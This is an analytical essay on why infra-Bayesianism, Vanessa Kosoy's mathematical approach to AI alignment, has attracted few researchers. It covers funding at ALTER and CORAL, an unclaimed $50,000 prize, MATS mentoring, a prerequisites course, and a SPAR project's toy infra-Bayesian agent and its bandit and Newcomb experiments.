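Few people could follow Kosoy's path. She already had a profession to fall back on when she began writing forum posts, which no university would count as publications, and she found a funder willing to pay her because of them. A 25-year-old who did the same would give up the years in which academics normally build a publication record. The path is more realistic for someone in mid-career with savings, but that person may have a family to support and a much higher salary to give up.

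### Does academic language help?

Kosoy thanks Shalev-Shwartz for stressing the need for examples, and the first example in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* is about traffic lights. Each day, a city decides how long every light stays red or green, then measures the traffic. The simplest textbook model, the stochastic bandit, assumes that a given setting always produces the same distribution of traffic, which is false if drivers change their habits. Another standard model, the adversarial bandit, lets the traffic change arbitrarily, but unlike Kosoy's method, it needs either a limited number of settings or a regular relationship between the settings and the results.

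In a small version of the example, the residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average total number of trips is fixed, but nobody can predict how the trips will divide between the two. Each route crosses a third road at its own set of lights. If a light is red for r seconds and green for g seconds, a driver meets a red light with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait is

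r² / (2(r + g)).

Suppose both sets of lights have a 90-second cycle. If the light is red for 30 seconds on the way to the beach and for 60 seconds on the way to the cinema, the average waits are 5 and 20 seconds, and the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema. If both lights are red for 45 seconds, the average wait is 11.25 seconds wherever people go. The even setting is also better for drivers on the third road, who pass both sets of lights and wait an average of 22.5 seconds in total instead of 25.

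A learning theorist can see the point of this without having heard of AI alignment. The other papers use similar examples. Appel and Kosoy mention household robots, self-driving cars and investment portfolios, and Kosoy describes a messaging app that suggests emojis.

The change from "imprecise" to "robust" bandits also connects the work to robust reinforcement learning, an established subject. When Appel and Kosoy improved a published bound there, reviewers could recognise the advance without deciding whether infra-Bayesianism was important. Someone who writes such a paper can also apply for jobs as a learning theorist, a description any computer science department will understand.

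The disadvantage is that a reader who likes the papers may never discover the larger theory. The journal paper cites no forum posts and gives few clues that the traffic lights are related to predictors, physicalism or AI alignment. Pathak, the only mainstream learning theorist known to have joined CORAL, was already asking about Kosoy's mentoring programme on the forum in 2025, which suggests the forum played at least some part in recruiting him.

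Authors can use academic terms and still state their purpose. Kosoy and Pathak do this by beginning with the danger of an artificial superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours, and they cite a 2026 forum post by David Dalrymple for cases where ordinary probabilities aren't enough. On balance, the new language has probably helped, because it has made part of the subject safe for an academic to work on. A few sentences in a paper would be enough to tell readers that the wider theory exists.

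### The attraction of working on existing AI systems

People who come to infra-Bayesianism because of AI safety will find far more AI safety job openings outside agent foundations than in it. In Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of technical AI safety researchers, only about eight of 600 worked at organisations devoted to agent foundations.

Even mathematicians who want to work on AI safety have plenty of other problems to choose from. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists 59 numbered problems, most of them about neural networks. Examples include why some abilities appear suddenly during training, why certain batch sizes work better than others, and how quickly a model loses its safety training when developers train it further. Seven of the 59 cite Kosoy's work or mention infra-Bayesianism by name. One of the seven is whether infra-Bayesian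 learners would reach a stable outcome when they repeatedly play against changing opponents.

Seven problems out of 59 is a lot for the institute to give a programme with so few researchers, but some of the seven would take a mathematician back to working on neural networks. For example, AISI asks whether the measure of difficulty in Kosoy's paper on ambiguous predictions could help to predict which models will resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher on that problem would need to know Kosoy's paper but would also run experiments on existing systems.

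Experiments can quickly show whether an idea is wrong. Kosoy told Petillo that her research had much less contact with experiments than singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to studying how neural networks change during training. She planned to set up an experimental group to work closely with her but hadn't got around to it. Singular learning theory is also difficult, which suggests that difficult mathematics alone isn't enough to keep people away.

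Kosoy argues for theory because we can't learn from experiments alone how a much more powerful AI will behave, since a trend may hold for years and then break. She compares this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could keep arguing that something else caused the warming. Trial and error is also unacceptable once a single failure could kill everyone.

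This is a good argument for having a theory, but not necessarily for having this one. A mathematician who accepted it might prefer to study why neural networks learn so well, because companies are building those systems. Kosoy leaves deep learning out of her programme for now because nobody understands it well enough mathematically. She hopes that others will eventually explain it and that their theory will fit together with hers. If that doesn't happen, she thinks engineers could still design practical systems by analogy with simpler ones that have proofs, as they did when they based deep Q-learning, a way of training neural networks by reward, on the older Q-learning method. Someone who doubts both possibilities has little reason to learn infra-Bayesianism for the sake of AI safety.

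### Is there enough time for theory?

MIRI spent years trying to develop a mathematical foundation for AI alignment. By the time of the interview with Petillo, it had turned to outreach and policy because, according to Kosoy, people there expected dangerous AI to arrive before the theory could be developed. MIRI still supported the subject to some extent. It commissioned Gelb's explanations, and Appel and Kosoy thanked it among their funders in 2025. But newcomers could no longer assume that the organisation best known for this kind of research would want to hire them for it.

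Kosoy disagreed with MIRI's priorities. If governments delayed dangerous AI, she said, they would only be "buying us time", and someone would still have to work out how to build a safe system. She considered foundational theory the most important use of that time. She also thought that forecasts of human-level AI within ten years were "a little extreme", and that AI that threatened humanity's existence was probably still several decades away.

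The argument about delay holds only if the delay is long enough. A treaty that gained three years would be of little use to a research programme that needed 30. MIRI's position also has a weakness, because if a delay is worth fighting for, somebody should be preparing to use it, and people who are good at mathematics may have little to contribute to a policy campaign.

Kosoy's timeline now looks too long. In the interview, she said that language models were superhuman at most in the breadth of their knowledge. Less than three years later, GPT-6 Astra improved the main result of the paper that Kosoy and Pathak were writing. Proving theorems is different from escaping human control, but several more decades of safety seem unlikely when an AI can already contribute original research in Kosoy's specialty.

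The same progress speeds up theoretical work, which supports Kosoy's side of the argument. Suppose the three current researchers would need 40 years to finish the theory, spending half the time on proofs and half on choosing the right definitions. If AI only made the proofs ten times faster, they would need 22 years. If it also halved the time they spent on definitions, they would need 12. These numbers are only illustrative, but even 12 years would be too long for someone who expects dangerous AI within five.

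### Perhaps people don't think it is worth doing

Many researchers may face no obstacle to working on infra-Bayesianism, but have heard enough about it to decide, quite reasonably, that it is unlikely to make AI safer. The work could take too long to be useful. The theory has no established connection to neural networks, and Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results suggest that efficient algorithms will exist only in special cases. Even someone who likes the mathematics could expect a different theory of agents to turn out to be right.

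The small size of the field is an argument for joining it. Kosoy thinks that AI alignment has neglected theory compared with experiments, so additional effort should go to theory. A fourth researcher would increase the number of people with positions in infra-Bayesianism by a third, whereas one more person would increase the number in technical AI safety research as a whole by about 1/600. If benefits rise in proportion to effort, a researcher would do twice as much good by joining infra-Bayesianism even if it were only a hundredth as valuable as all the rest of AI safety research.

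But benefits may not rise in proportion to effort. In the earlier illustration, a fourth researcher would cut the 40 years to 30, which makes no difference if the theory has to be ready in ten. The calculation also assumes that the newcomer would be equally good at either kind of work. Sceptics can therefore accept that infra-Bayesianism is neglected and still have good reasons not to work on it.

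Low expectations and practical obstacles are also hard to separate, because it takes so long to find out whether the theory is any good. Someone who gives it a 5% chance of being useful might spend ten hours looking into it but not 400. That person thinks the expected value is low, but a clearer explanation or a paid post could change the decision. For example, the mathematician who couldn't tell from the write-ups whether the theory was worth the time had also become less excited about mathematical alignment research in general, and thought that good pay might persuade undecided people.

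Demski's difficulties show that at least one interested researcher faced a real obstacle, but better explanations have so far brought in few new researchers.

The most useful evidence would come from people who learned the theory and then left, as most of the forum authors did. They had got past the mathematics and the poor write-ups, so their reasons would be more informative than those of someone who gave up after two posts. Matolcsi published a long criticism of the theory, but a person can criticise a theory and leave it for another reason, such as a job offer.

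An interviewer could ask researchers who left whether they would have stayed if offered three years' salary and a suitable problem. Those who say yes probably met a practical obstacle, while those who say no probably doubted the theory or preferred other work. The interviewer could then check these answers against what each person did next. Someone who moved to a different theory of agents probably objected to infra-Bayesianism in particular, while someone who went to run experiments at an AI company might have worried about time or wanted better pay or quicker results.

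People who never studied infra-Bayesianism would need different questions, because they can't say much about its quality. Kosoy asked people why they had decided not to apply to her 2025 mentoring programme, and someone could also ask the three people who dropped out of her first one. Nobody seems to have published a systematic set of answers from either group.

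## What have jobs, prizes and a dedicated organisation achieved?

At least four people have joined Kosoy in research positions since 2022. Two of them have left, and a third, Appel, had already been working on infra-Bayesianism for years, so Pathak is the only newcomer still there. The money has also let Kosoy and Appel continue their research, which may have mattered more than the recruiting.

### A job with almost no supervision

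In April 2022, a month after Demski advertised for someone to explain the theory, a new charity called ALTER advertised for someone to extend the wider agenda. David Manheim was ALTER's director, and Kosoy was on its board. ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* asked for a record of mathematical research that included original, non-trivial theorems. The typical candidate would have a PhD in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, but ALTER didn't require one. The job was full-time and remote, and paid between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, a range ALTER took from the salaries of American academics of all ranks.

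The researcher could pick from ten open problems, four of which involved infra-Bayesianism, or propose another that Kosoy thought important enough. One of the four was to find out how much infra-Bayesianism helps agents that keep meeting opponents from a large population. ALTER expected the researcher to produce results with "minimal or no guidance".

When someone asked Kosoy whom she would choose if she could have anyone, she suggested Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both leading professors of theoretical computer science. A reader replied that neither was likely to leave, since each surely earned more than $150,000, and had tenure and some of the world's best graduate students. Another reader thought that the right person might achieve more part-time than the wrong person would full-time.

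The people who showed an interest under the advertisement, by contrast, were too inexperienced. One had a mathematics degree and was studying for a master's in computer science, but had not yet proved anything original. ALTER answered that it needed people who could already contribute at a very high level, but offered to discuss funding or training for others. It was looking for someone good enough to work alone who didn't yet have a better job, and there can't be many such people in any one year.

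ALTER hired a mathematician, Vadim Weinstein, and later Gergely Szucs, who worked on quantum mechanics with Kosoy. In its update for the end of 2022, ALTER was excited about the progress Weinstein might make, but it had lost the money for his job. That money was a grant from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund set up by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. ALTER stopped using the grant and looked for another way to pay Weinstein. Its bank also blocked it from receiving money from international organisations, so for a while it couldn't collect its other grants either.

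ALTER received $320,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*. It later reached a settlement and returned the roughly two-thirds of the grant that it had not already spent or committed. Some of the remaining $107,000 or so may have gone to ALTER's other projects.

By June 2023, ALTER was recruiting a new researcher and reported that its first hire was "not as successful as hoped", so Weinstein had probably stopped working on the agenda within about a year. He isn't among the 26 people who have published substantial work on infra-Bayesianism, though he may have chosen one of the six problems that didn't involve it.

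Kosoy planned to change her approach by giving the next researcher more of her time and hiring people only once she understood what they intended to work on. ALTER also wanted a research manager, a position it considered critical, but had no money for one.

ALTER didn't explain what had gone wrong. The lack of guidance is an obvious possible cause, since Kosoy decided to change it, but Weinstein also spent part of his time there not knowing who would pay him. Guidance alone had not been enough earlier, when Kosoy offered mentoring and all three people she accepted dropped out.

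### The $50,000 prize

In September 2022, ALTER announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda. Four of the eight permitted topics involved infra-Bayesianism. Entrants had until 1 October 2023, and they could work in teams and publish the same work elsewhere.

A substantial entry needed either a new theorem that was hard to prove or a new and unexpected definition with many natural properties. ALTER gave four examples of older results that would have qualified when they were new, including a theorem from Kosoy's 2017 forecasting paper and the central definition of physicalism, with the theorems about it. All four came from Kosoy's work, some of it with Appel, so an outsider had to match what the founders had produced over several years.

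Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would score each from 0 to 4. The highest-scoring entry would win if its total was at least 12 out of 16. If no entry reached 12, ALTER would keep the money.

Kosoy ran the contest mainly to find people to hire, and ALTER would consider the winner for a research job. ALTER promised no mentoring, which Kosoy considered an advantage because the contest would identify people who could work with little guidance. She still expected to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server that entrants could join.

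The prize drew one entry, which the judges decided wasn't good enough. It was presumably "My submission to the ALTER Prize", a 2023 post by Lorxus listed on the Alignment Forum's infra-Bayesianism page. Lorxus had already put a great deal of work into the subject, including a long rewrite of the theory's foundations published that August.

The $50,000 prize was small for the work required, though large for a contest on an internet forum. If an entry takes six months, including time to learn the theory, a researcher who could earn $120,000 a year elsewhere would give up $60,000 and lose money even by winning. Someone who could earn $40,000 a year would give up $20,000 and need a 40% chance of winning to break even. Doubling the prize would lower that to 20%, which is still optimistic for a newcomer trying to prove a difficult theorem. The chance of a job made winning more valuable, but only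 to people who wanted that job.

A professor or doctoral student would have kept their salary while working on an entry, but would have had less time for research that their department would recognise. At the time, nobody had published a peer-reviewed paper on infra-Bayesianism.

The difficulty of the subject probably mattered as well. One reader was keen on the prize but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. Regular help from an expert might have changed that, but more money wouldn't have.

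We can't tell from one contest which of these problems was decisive, because its entrants faced all of them at once. We also don't know how many capable mathematicians heard of it, and the announcement appeared on forums that most learning theorists don't read. It would be fairer to test guidance by offering the same prize with a weekly call, and money by paying a few promising applicants a salary while they worked on their entries.

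Forum readers do respond to some prizes. Wentworth's contest for an explanation of the theory found a worthy winner in 2023 with less than a thirtieth of the money. But a good explanation takes much less time than a new theorem, and the writer can be fairly sure of finishing it.

The failure at least cost ALTER little, since it didn't have to award the $50,000, whereas a bad hire draws a salary and takes up much of the supervisor's attention.

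### From ALTER to CORAL

The money to replace the FTX grant came from a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole sum goes. By December 2023 the money was being managed by a new American project, which became CORAL. ALTER (2023) described the project as independent but said that ALTER would support its work. The project's fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation called Ashgro, held its money and handled its administration so that the researchers didn't have to set up their own charity.

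The project hired Szucs, who has a PhD in mathematics from Stanford, according to Gergely and Kōshin's *Announcement learning theory online course*. ALTER also received $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for research on learning theory and mathematical alignment, nearly the same amount as the original FTX grant. It was considering giving some of this money to the American project.

ALTER had recently gathered a list of people interested in mathematical AI alignment and received well over 100 responses. Most of them may have preferred some other theory, and an online form takes only a few minutes to fill in. But if one in twenty had been both suitable and willing to work on Kosoy's agenda, the project would have had at least five candidates, more people than it has ever employed at once.

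Szucs first completed a project on physicalism. ALTER (2024) also credits him with the post on quantum mechanics that appeared under the name Yegreg. He then tentatively planned to study regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy published a paper on that subject in 2025, without Szucs as a co-author. By July 2025 he had left to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment, having stayed for between 14 months and about two years.

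A funder probably could not have prevented Szucs's departure. He had the right degree, a salary, a suitable problem and regular contact with Kosoy, and he produced one of the few serious extensions of physicalism. He seems to have wanted to do something else. Losing one person would matter little in a large field, but here it removed a third of the staff.

Appel joined the payroll by May 2024, when MIRI was moving away from mathematical work and the project was using the name ALTER-US. The hire didn't add a researcher to the field, but it may have kept one from leaving. Appel had more experience with the theory than anyone except Kosoy, and a year later presented their joint paper at the Conference on Learning Theory, which a beginner probably couldn't have done so soon.

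At the end of 2024, ALTER reported that a contract under Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government's research funding agency ARIA, was funding Kosoy's research. The contract went to Ashgro, which paid ALTER as a subcontractor. ALTER employed Kosoy, who led the research and managed the team in the United States. The contract also paid for a small part of Manheim's time as a manager. This arrangement meant that Kosoy didn't have to do all of the administration herself.

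ALTER (2025) described Kosoy's team as a separate organisation with new and additional support. The team may still rely on a fiscal sponsor, because its donation page, *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*, lists it as a fiscally sponsored project in Wilmington, Delaware.

In May 2024 ALTER reported promising directions but no additional concrete outputs from the project. Fourteen months later it could list Appel and Kosoy's conference paper, a forthcoming journal paper and a new preprint. The journal paper came from Kosoy's master's thesis, which she wrote on a university scholarship, so CORAL can't take credit for all three. The other two papers came from the two people who already knew the theory best. So far, paying them to do research has produced more than paying new people to join them.

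### The request for a third researcher

After Szucs left, CORAL looked for a replacement. Kosoy applied for funding on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The application was for about a year of salary, employment costs, administration and conference travel for a third researcher. It raised no money and received no comments.

The undated application describes a team of two, Kosoy and Appel. Szucs was already on the staff when Appel was hired and was still teaching for ALTER in early 2025, so Kosoy probably wrote the application after Szucs left that year. It must predate October 2026, because Pathak had joined by then.

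CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, the donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having several funders protects an organisation if one disappears, as FTX did, but each has its own forms and deadlines, which can take Kosoy, the main researcher, away from research.

When asked how the project might fail, Kosoy said that CORAL might not find a suitable researcher, that it might hire someone who turned out not to be skilled enough, or that the research direction might not work. She didn't mention that a good researcher might leave after a year or two, although this had just happened if the dating is right.

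Pathak joined even though the appeal on Manifund raised nothing, so either the money came from elsewhere or CORAL already had enough. There doesn't seem to be a public account of when or how he was recruited. At the end of 2025, ALTER said only that Kosoy was working "with several others". Kosoy and Pathak spent a few months discussing their October 2026 paper with AI models, so they were probably working together by the summer.

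Pathak already had some connection to the subject. In *All of Vinayak Pathak's Comments + Replies*, he defends VC theory, a classical account of how much data a learner needs, against a criticism from people who study neural networks, but agrees that the theory explains those networks badly. He had also asked about Kosoy's 2025 mentoring programme. Kosoy had wanted to hire people whose plans she understood, and a published learning theorist who has already shown interest in the agenda is much easier to assess than a stranger.

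### What one more researcher costs

Kosoy's application doesn't show how much a third researcher would have cost, but ALTER's 2022 salary range allows a rough estimate. The table is based on three assumptions: employment costs add 15% to the salary, travel costs $7,000 a year, and administration adds 10% to everything else.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $60,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
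| Employment costs | $9,000 | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| Travel | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Administration | $7,600 | $14,500 | $21,400 |
| Total for one year | $83,600 | $159,500 | $235,400 |

The middle figure, about $160,000, fits what CORAL was spending. Its $400,000 comes to $200,000 each for two people, or $160,000 per full-time researcher if CORAL was also paying Szucs for half of that year. At $160,000 a year, the ALTER prize would have paid for less than four months of one researcher's work.

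Salaries have probably risen since 2022, so the true cost may be somewhat higher. The estimate also leaves out the time Kosoy and Appel would spend on training, which wouldn't appear in any budget.

### Why one year of funding makes recruiting harder

When a reader asked how long the 2022 job would last, ALTER answered that it would continue until someone solved AI alignment or the AI apocalypse arrived, unless either side was dissatisfied or the money ran out. Funding ran out seven months later, and anyone now considering a position at CORAL can look that up.

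A year is a short time to learn a theory and publish new mathematics. Suppose a new researcher spends three months learning the theory and six months proving something worth publishing. That leaves three months to write the paper and get it accepted, and the journal that published Kosoy's thesis took eight. The researcher would have to apply for the next job with an unfinished paper on a subject that few employers have heard of. Universities often advertise positions most of a year before they begin, so the researcher might have to apply while still learning the theory.

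People who can prove original theorems can usually get a two- or three-year university research post or a permanent job in industry. They might still choose CORAL if they cared strongly about the agenda, had savings, or could easily return to their old job. A mathematician with children and a mortgage probably would not, even if the problems interested them.

Short-term funding also affects whom an organisation is willing to hire. If CORAL has money for three years, it can hire someone promising who needs the first year to learn, but with money for only one year it needs someone who can produce results almost immediately, and hardly anyone outside the group knows the theory well enough to do that. This may be part of why ALTER aimed both its advertisement and its prize at people who needed no help.

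CORAL's funding has improved. ALTER (2026) reported in the middle of the year that ARIA, Open Philanthropy (a large American funder) and the British government's AI Security Institute were funding Kosoy's salary and her team until about the end of 2027. By December 2026, little more than a year of that funding remained, so unless the funders renew early, CORAL can't promise a fourth researcher funding for much longer than the period proposed for the third in the Manifund application.

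On the middle estimate, a three-year position would cost about $480,000. A funder could instead guarantee six months' pay in case CORAL ran out of money to renew the researcher's contract. This would cost about $80,000, and only if that happened. Neither option would have kept Szucs, but either would make CORAL less risky for a mathematician who could take a three-year university post instead.

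## What have training programmes achieved?

Training programmes let people try infra-Bayesianism for a few months without anyone having to offer them a long-term job. Kosoy mentored newcomers in MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced AI safety researchers. Gergely Szucs later taught an online course in the prerequisite mathematics, and in 2026 Paul Rapoport led a project in SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme. Together, these have produced several smaller projects and one research paper. Only one participant seems to have gone on to a long-term position working on Kosoy's agenda, and that person has probably left.

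| | MATS track | Learning theory course | SPAR project |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Winter 2022 and winter 2023 | March to April 2025 | February to May 2026 |
| Mentor or teacher | Kosoy | Szucs | Rapoport |
| Entry requirements | Original theorems, solutions to set problems | Ability of a mathematics undergraduate, solutions to set problems | Up to the mentor; SPAR asks for no research experience |
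| Time | About 10 weeks, full-time | 6 weeks, 4 hours a week | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week |
| Participants | No public figure | No public figure | 14 |
| Output | At least five projects | No published research | One paper |
| Still working on the theory | No known case | No known case | Too early to tell |

### Kosoy's track in MATS

Getting into Kosoy's track required almost as much experience as getting the job at ALTER. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, an ideal candidate had proved difficult original theorems, could turn a vague idea into rigorous mathematics, and knew topology, functional analysis, probability and the theory of computation. Applicants also had to solve some mathematical problems. After the deadline, someone told Kosoy that they could probably write tedious proofs for two of them but had not found a way to solve another.

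Kosoy met her scholars as a group for an hour a week, usually answered messages within a day or two, and gave detailed comments on drafts. The track's web page linked to a long criticism of infra-Bayesianism, so applicants could read it before committing to spend a winter on the theory.

This went better than Kosoy's first attempt at mentoring, when all three trainees dropped out. Late in 2023 she linked to three pieces of work from the first cohort and said the most impressive one was still unpublished. In February 2025 she gave five examples of projects her MATS scholars had completed. Matolcsi's criticism and Malyasova's post on population games both appeared in early 2023, around the time the first cohort would have finished, so they may be among the five.

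One scholar from the first cohort took a long-term position on the agenda. This was probably Szucs, who had been working with Kosoy for about two years when Gergely and Kōshin announced the online course in early 2025. None of Kosoy's other recruits fits the dates. If it was Szucs, MATS did more for recruitment than the $50,000 prize, which led to no known hire. MATS let Kosoy watch a scholar work for months before anyone had to decide about a salary.

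Most scholars had other options when the programme ended. MATS asked everyone in its winter 2023–24 cohort, not just Kosoy's group, what stood in the way of a career in alignment. Finding mentors and collaborators were among the obstacles that shrank the most during the programme, while funding became a bigger one. More than half of the final presentations involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A scholar who had spent the winter on infra-Bayesianism could look for one of the very few jobs in it or follow friends into the much larger field of interpretability.

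Kosoy doesn't appear to have led a third MATS track. She had also planned to bring researchers to Israel for a short internship, but postponed it indefinitely because of the war that began in October 2023. She joined the second MATS round at the last moment and suggested it to people who had been considering the internship. The internship doesn't appear to have gone ahead since.

When a lack of money stopped Kosoy from running her own summer programme in 2025, she directed applicants to the fellowship run by PIBBSS, another AI safety research organisation. She signed up to mentor there again in summer 2026, this time saying that exceptional fellows might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards if it had the money. That could help with the problem the MATS scholars faced, though a conditional offer is a weak reason to turn down another job. Pathak joined CORAL at about the time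 a former PIBBSS fellow would have, but no public source links him to the fellowship.

### A course in the prerequisites

Szucs organised his course with Kōshin of the Monastic Academy, who handled the logistics. It began as difficult questions Szucs had written for an AI safety workshop in summer 2024. The two organisers decided to teach what people would need to know to answer them, realised this would take a long course, and ran a six-week trial first.

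Each week had a one-hour video lecture, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of problems. Applicants didn't need a degree or much specialist knowledge, but had to be about as good at mathematics as someone finishing a degree in it. The entrance problems included one fairly easy question and one hard one, partly so that Szucs could choose a group of similar ability and teach at the right level.

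Participants paid $200 and got back $25 for each week they attended, plus $50 for finishing, so anyone who completed the course paid nothing. ARIA, which was also paying for Kosoy's work, covered the refunds. A refundable deposit is a cheap way to discourage people from signing up on a whim, which matters for an online course. The organisers don't seem to have published how many people finished.

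There was some demand. After the deadline, Gergely and Kōshin reported "a very promising number of submissions". One person assumed from the timing that the course was connected to Kosoy's 2025 mentoring programme, and put off deciding about the programme until after the course.

But the trial covered only the beginning of the subject. The organisers' larger plan ran from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism, and 24 hours is less than a sixth of the 150 hours assumed earlier for a university course. Someone who attended every session could still have had most of the prerequisites left to learn. There seems to have been no second course. By July 2025, less than three months after the last session, Szucs, the only teacher, had left ALTER.

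### A project for programmers

SPAR's *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026, most of them about language models, policy or security. Rapoport's project aimed to build a proof-of-concept reinforcement learning agent that used infra-Bayesianism instead of ordinary probability and would converge to the best policy on problems like Newcomb's.

The round ran from 16 February to 16 May. SPAR didn't require research experience and said many successful participants had none, though each mentor decided whom to accept. Rapoport took fourteen people. They make up more than half of the 26 people who have published substantial work on the theory.

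The project also filled a gap that the field's leading researchers had left. In *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles*, a blogger complained in November 2025 that the leading researchers they had spoken to were "bizarrely uninterested" in how to build such an agent. According to the blogger, these researchers stuck to proofs about regret and treated the practical question as either dull or already solved. This is one person's account of private conversations, but it fits what Kosoy and Appel have published.

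### How the agent stores its beliefs

Rapoport's team stored each infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, which are the corners of the set. Suppose the agent knows that option 1's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7, and option 2's is between 0.4 and 0.8. The four corners are (0.3, 0.4), (0.3, 0.8), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.8). Checking them gives a worst case of 0.3 for option 1 and 0.4 for option 2.

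The program builds more complicated beliefs by combining simpler ones, either by taking their weighted average or by taking the worst case. It can nest these operations, so an agent can be Bayesian about one question and assume the worst about another.

The program also avoids storing the whole history. When the rounds are independent, the order of wins and losses doesn't matter, so the agent only has to remember how often it has tried each option and how often it has won. Ten tries can go in 1,024 different orders but have only 11 possible totals. If a hypothesis gives an option a chance p of winning, the probability of any particular sequence with R wins in N tries is

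pᴿ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

Seven wins in ten tries therefore favour a 0.7 chance of winning over a 0.3 chance by about 30 to 1. After each round, the program updates its counts and its list of a-measures by the consistent rule from the urn example, then picks the best policy from a fixed list.

A list of corners doubles in length with each option whose range varies independently, so two options give four corners and 20 give more than a million. This is one reason an approach that works on a toy problem may not work on a realistic one.

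### What the agent could do

The team first checked that the agent behaved like an ordinary Bayesian agent when it had no Knightian uncertainty. The two agents' results were identical in four two-option problems. This is a good test of the software because even a small mistake in the update would probably have made the results differ.

In the next experiment, the chances of winning could change every round within the ranges above. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose option 2, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points per round. At worst, option 1 would have won 70% of the time and option 2 only 40%, so over 100 rounds the agent could have earned 30 points less than the best choice would have. An agent that always chose option 1 could have earned 50 points less than the best choice.

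The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because each rival Bayesian agent was certain of a single corner of the ranges. A Bayesian who thought every combination in the ranges equally likely would also have chosen option 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learned nothing, and would have stayed with option 2 even if option 1 had done better for a long time. That makes sense if an adversary might be setting a trap, but it would be wasteful if the results were ordinary chance.

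In the experiment with safe and risky worlds, one option won 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to learn which was which. The published regrets imply that each run had 100 rounds and that, in a risky world, the option that won more often had a 1% chance per try of losing 1,000 points. That option therefore averaged 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points per try, compared with 0.3 for the other.

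At first the agent can't tell the two options apart. In its worst case, a risky world, each is worth −4.5 on average, so it picks one at random. If it wins, the chance that it has picked the trap rises from 50% to 70%. In the risky world, that option is now worth −6.42 and the other −2.58, so the agent switches to avoid the option that now seems more likely to win.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
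|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Each try of the trap adds 9.6 points of regret, so in a typical run the infra-Bayesian agent tried it once and the misinformed Bayesian more than 60 times. The team also tested Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weights and acts as if it were true. It barely helped the misinformed agent, whose catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

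In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse option in 99 rounds out of 100, so it would have earned about 30 points instead of a possible 70. A Bayesian who wrongly believed that 99% of worlds were risky would probably have done much the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the infra-Bayesian agent is better than a deliberately pessimistic Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its designer doesn't have to guess how common risky worlds are, but the designer still has to decide that caution is worth the lost points.

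On Newcomb's problem, the agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible average at every level of predictor accuracy. Against a perfect predictor, the agent took one box and earned $10, whereas someone who reasoned that the boxes were already filled would have taken both and earned $1. Against a predictor that guessed at random, the agent took both boxes and earned an average of $6, compared with $5 for taking one. The agent also found the best strategy in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, a related puzzle in which someone must choose a city while Death waits in the one it expects them to choose. Some of these problems require the agent to choose at random.

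Rapoport had hoped for an agent that would converge to the best policy on such problems. This agent had nothing to learn, and the result would be much stronger if the agent had to discover that it was facing a predictor. The result also doesn't distinguish infra-Bayesianism from evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the prediction and also recommends taking one box against a good predictor.

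The team acknowledged that regret still grew in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas in Kosoy's theorems for bandits it grows with the square root of that number. Part of the difference comes from the benchmark, since by Kosoy's standard an agent that always chooses option 2 in the experiment with ranges has no regret.

### What the workshop paper is worth

A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) in Montreal accepted the team's paper. According to RLC's *Finding the Frame*, the workshop was for research that questions the basic assumptions of reinforcement learning. Realizability is one of those assumptions, so the paper suited the workshop, which gave infra-Bayesianism an audience that doesn't usually read alignment forums.

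The workshop had a lower bar for acceptance than the conferences and the journal that published Kosoy's work. It took papers of up to seven pages, including ones under review elsewhere, and a notice to a reinforcement learning mailing list invited all submissions to the poster session (Dave, 2026, *RLC Workshop*). Acceptance probably means that the organisers found the paper relevant and reasonable, not that referees had checked every detail. Still, it gave people who may never have done research something to show a future employer or supervisor.

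The paper is also some evidence that better write-ups help. The team cited two parts of Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, alongside the 2020 posts, so at least one group of newcomers has used it in research.

### Why programming fits into three months

A SPAR participant has between 65 and 260 hours in total. By the estimate given earlier, someone who can already write proofs needs about 600 hours just to learn the mathematics behind the general theory. Even a full-time MATS scholar has only about 400 hours, which explains why Kosoy wanted people who already knew topology and functional analysis. Rapoport's participants could begin with finite lists and basic probability, and learn the rest as the program required.

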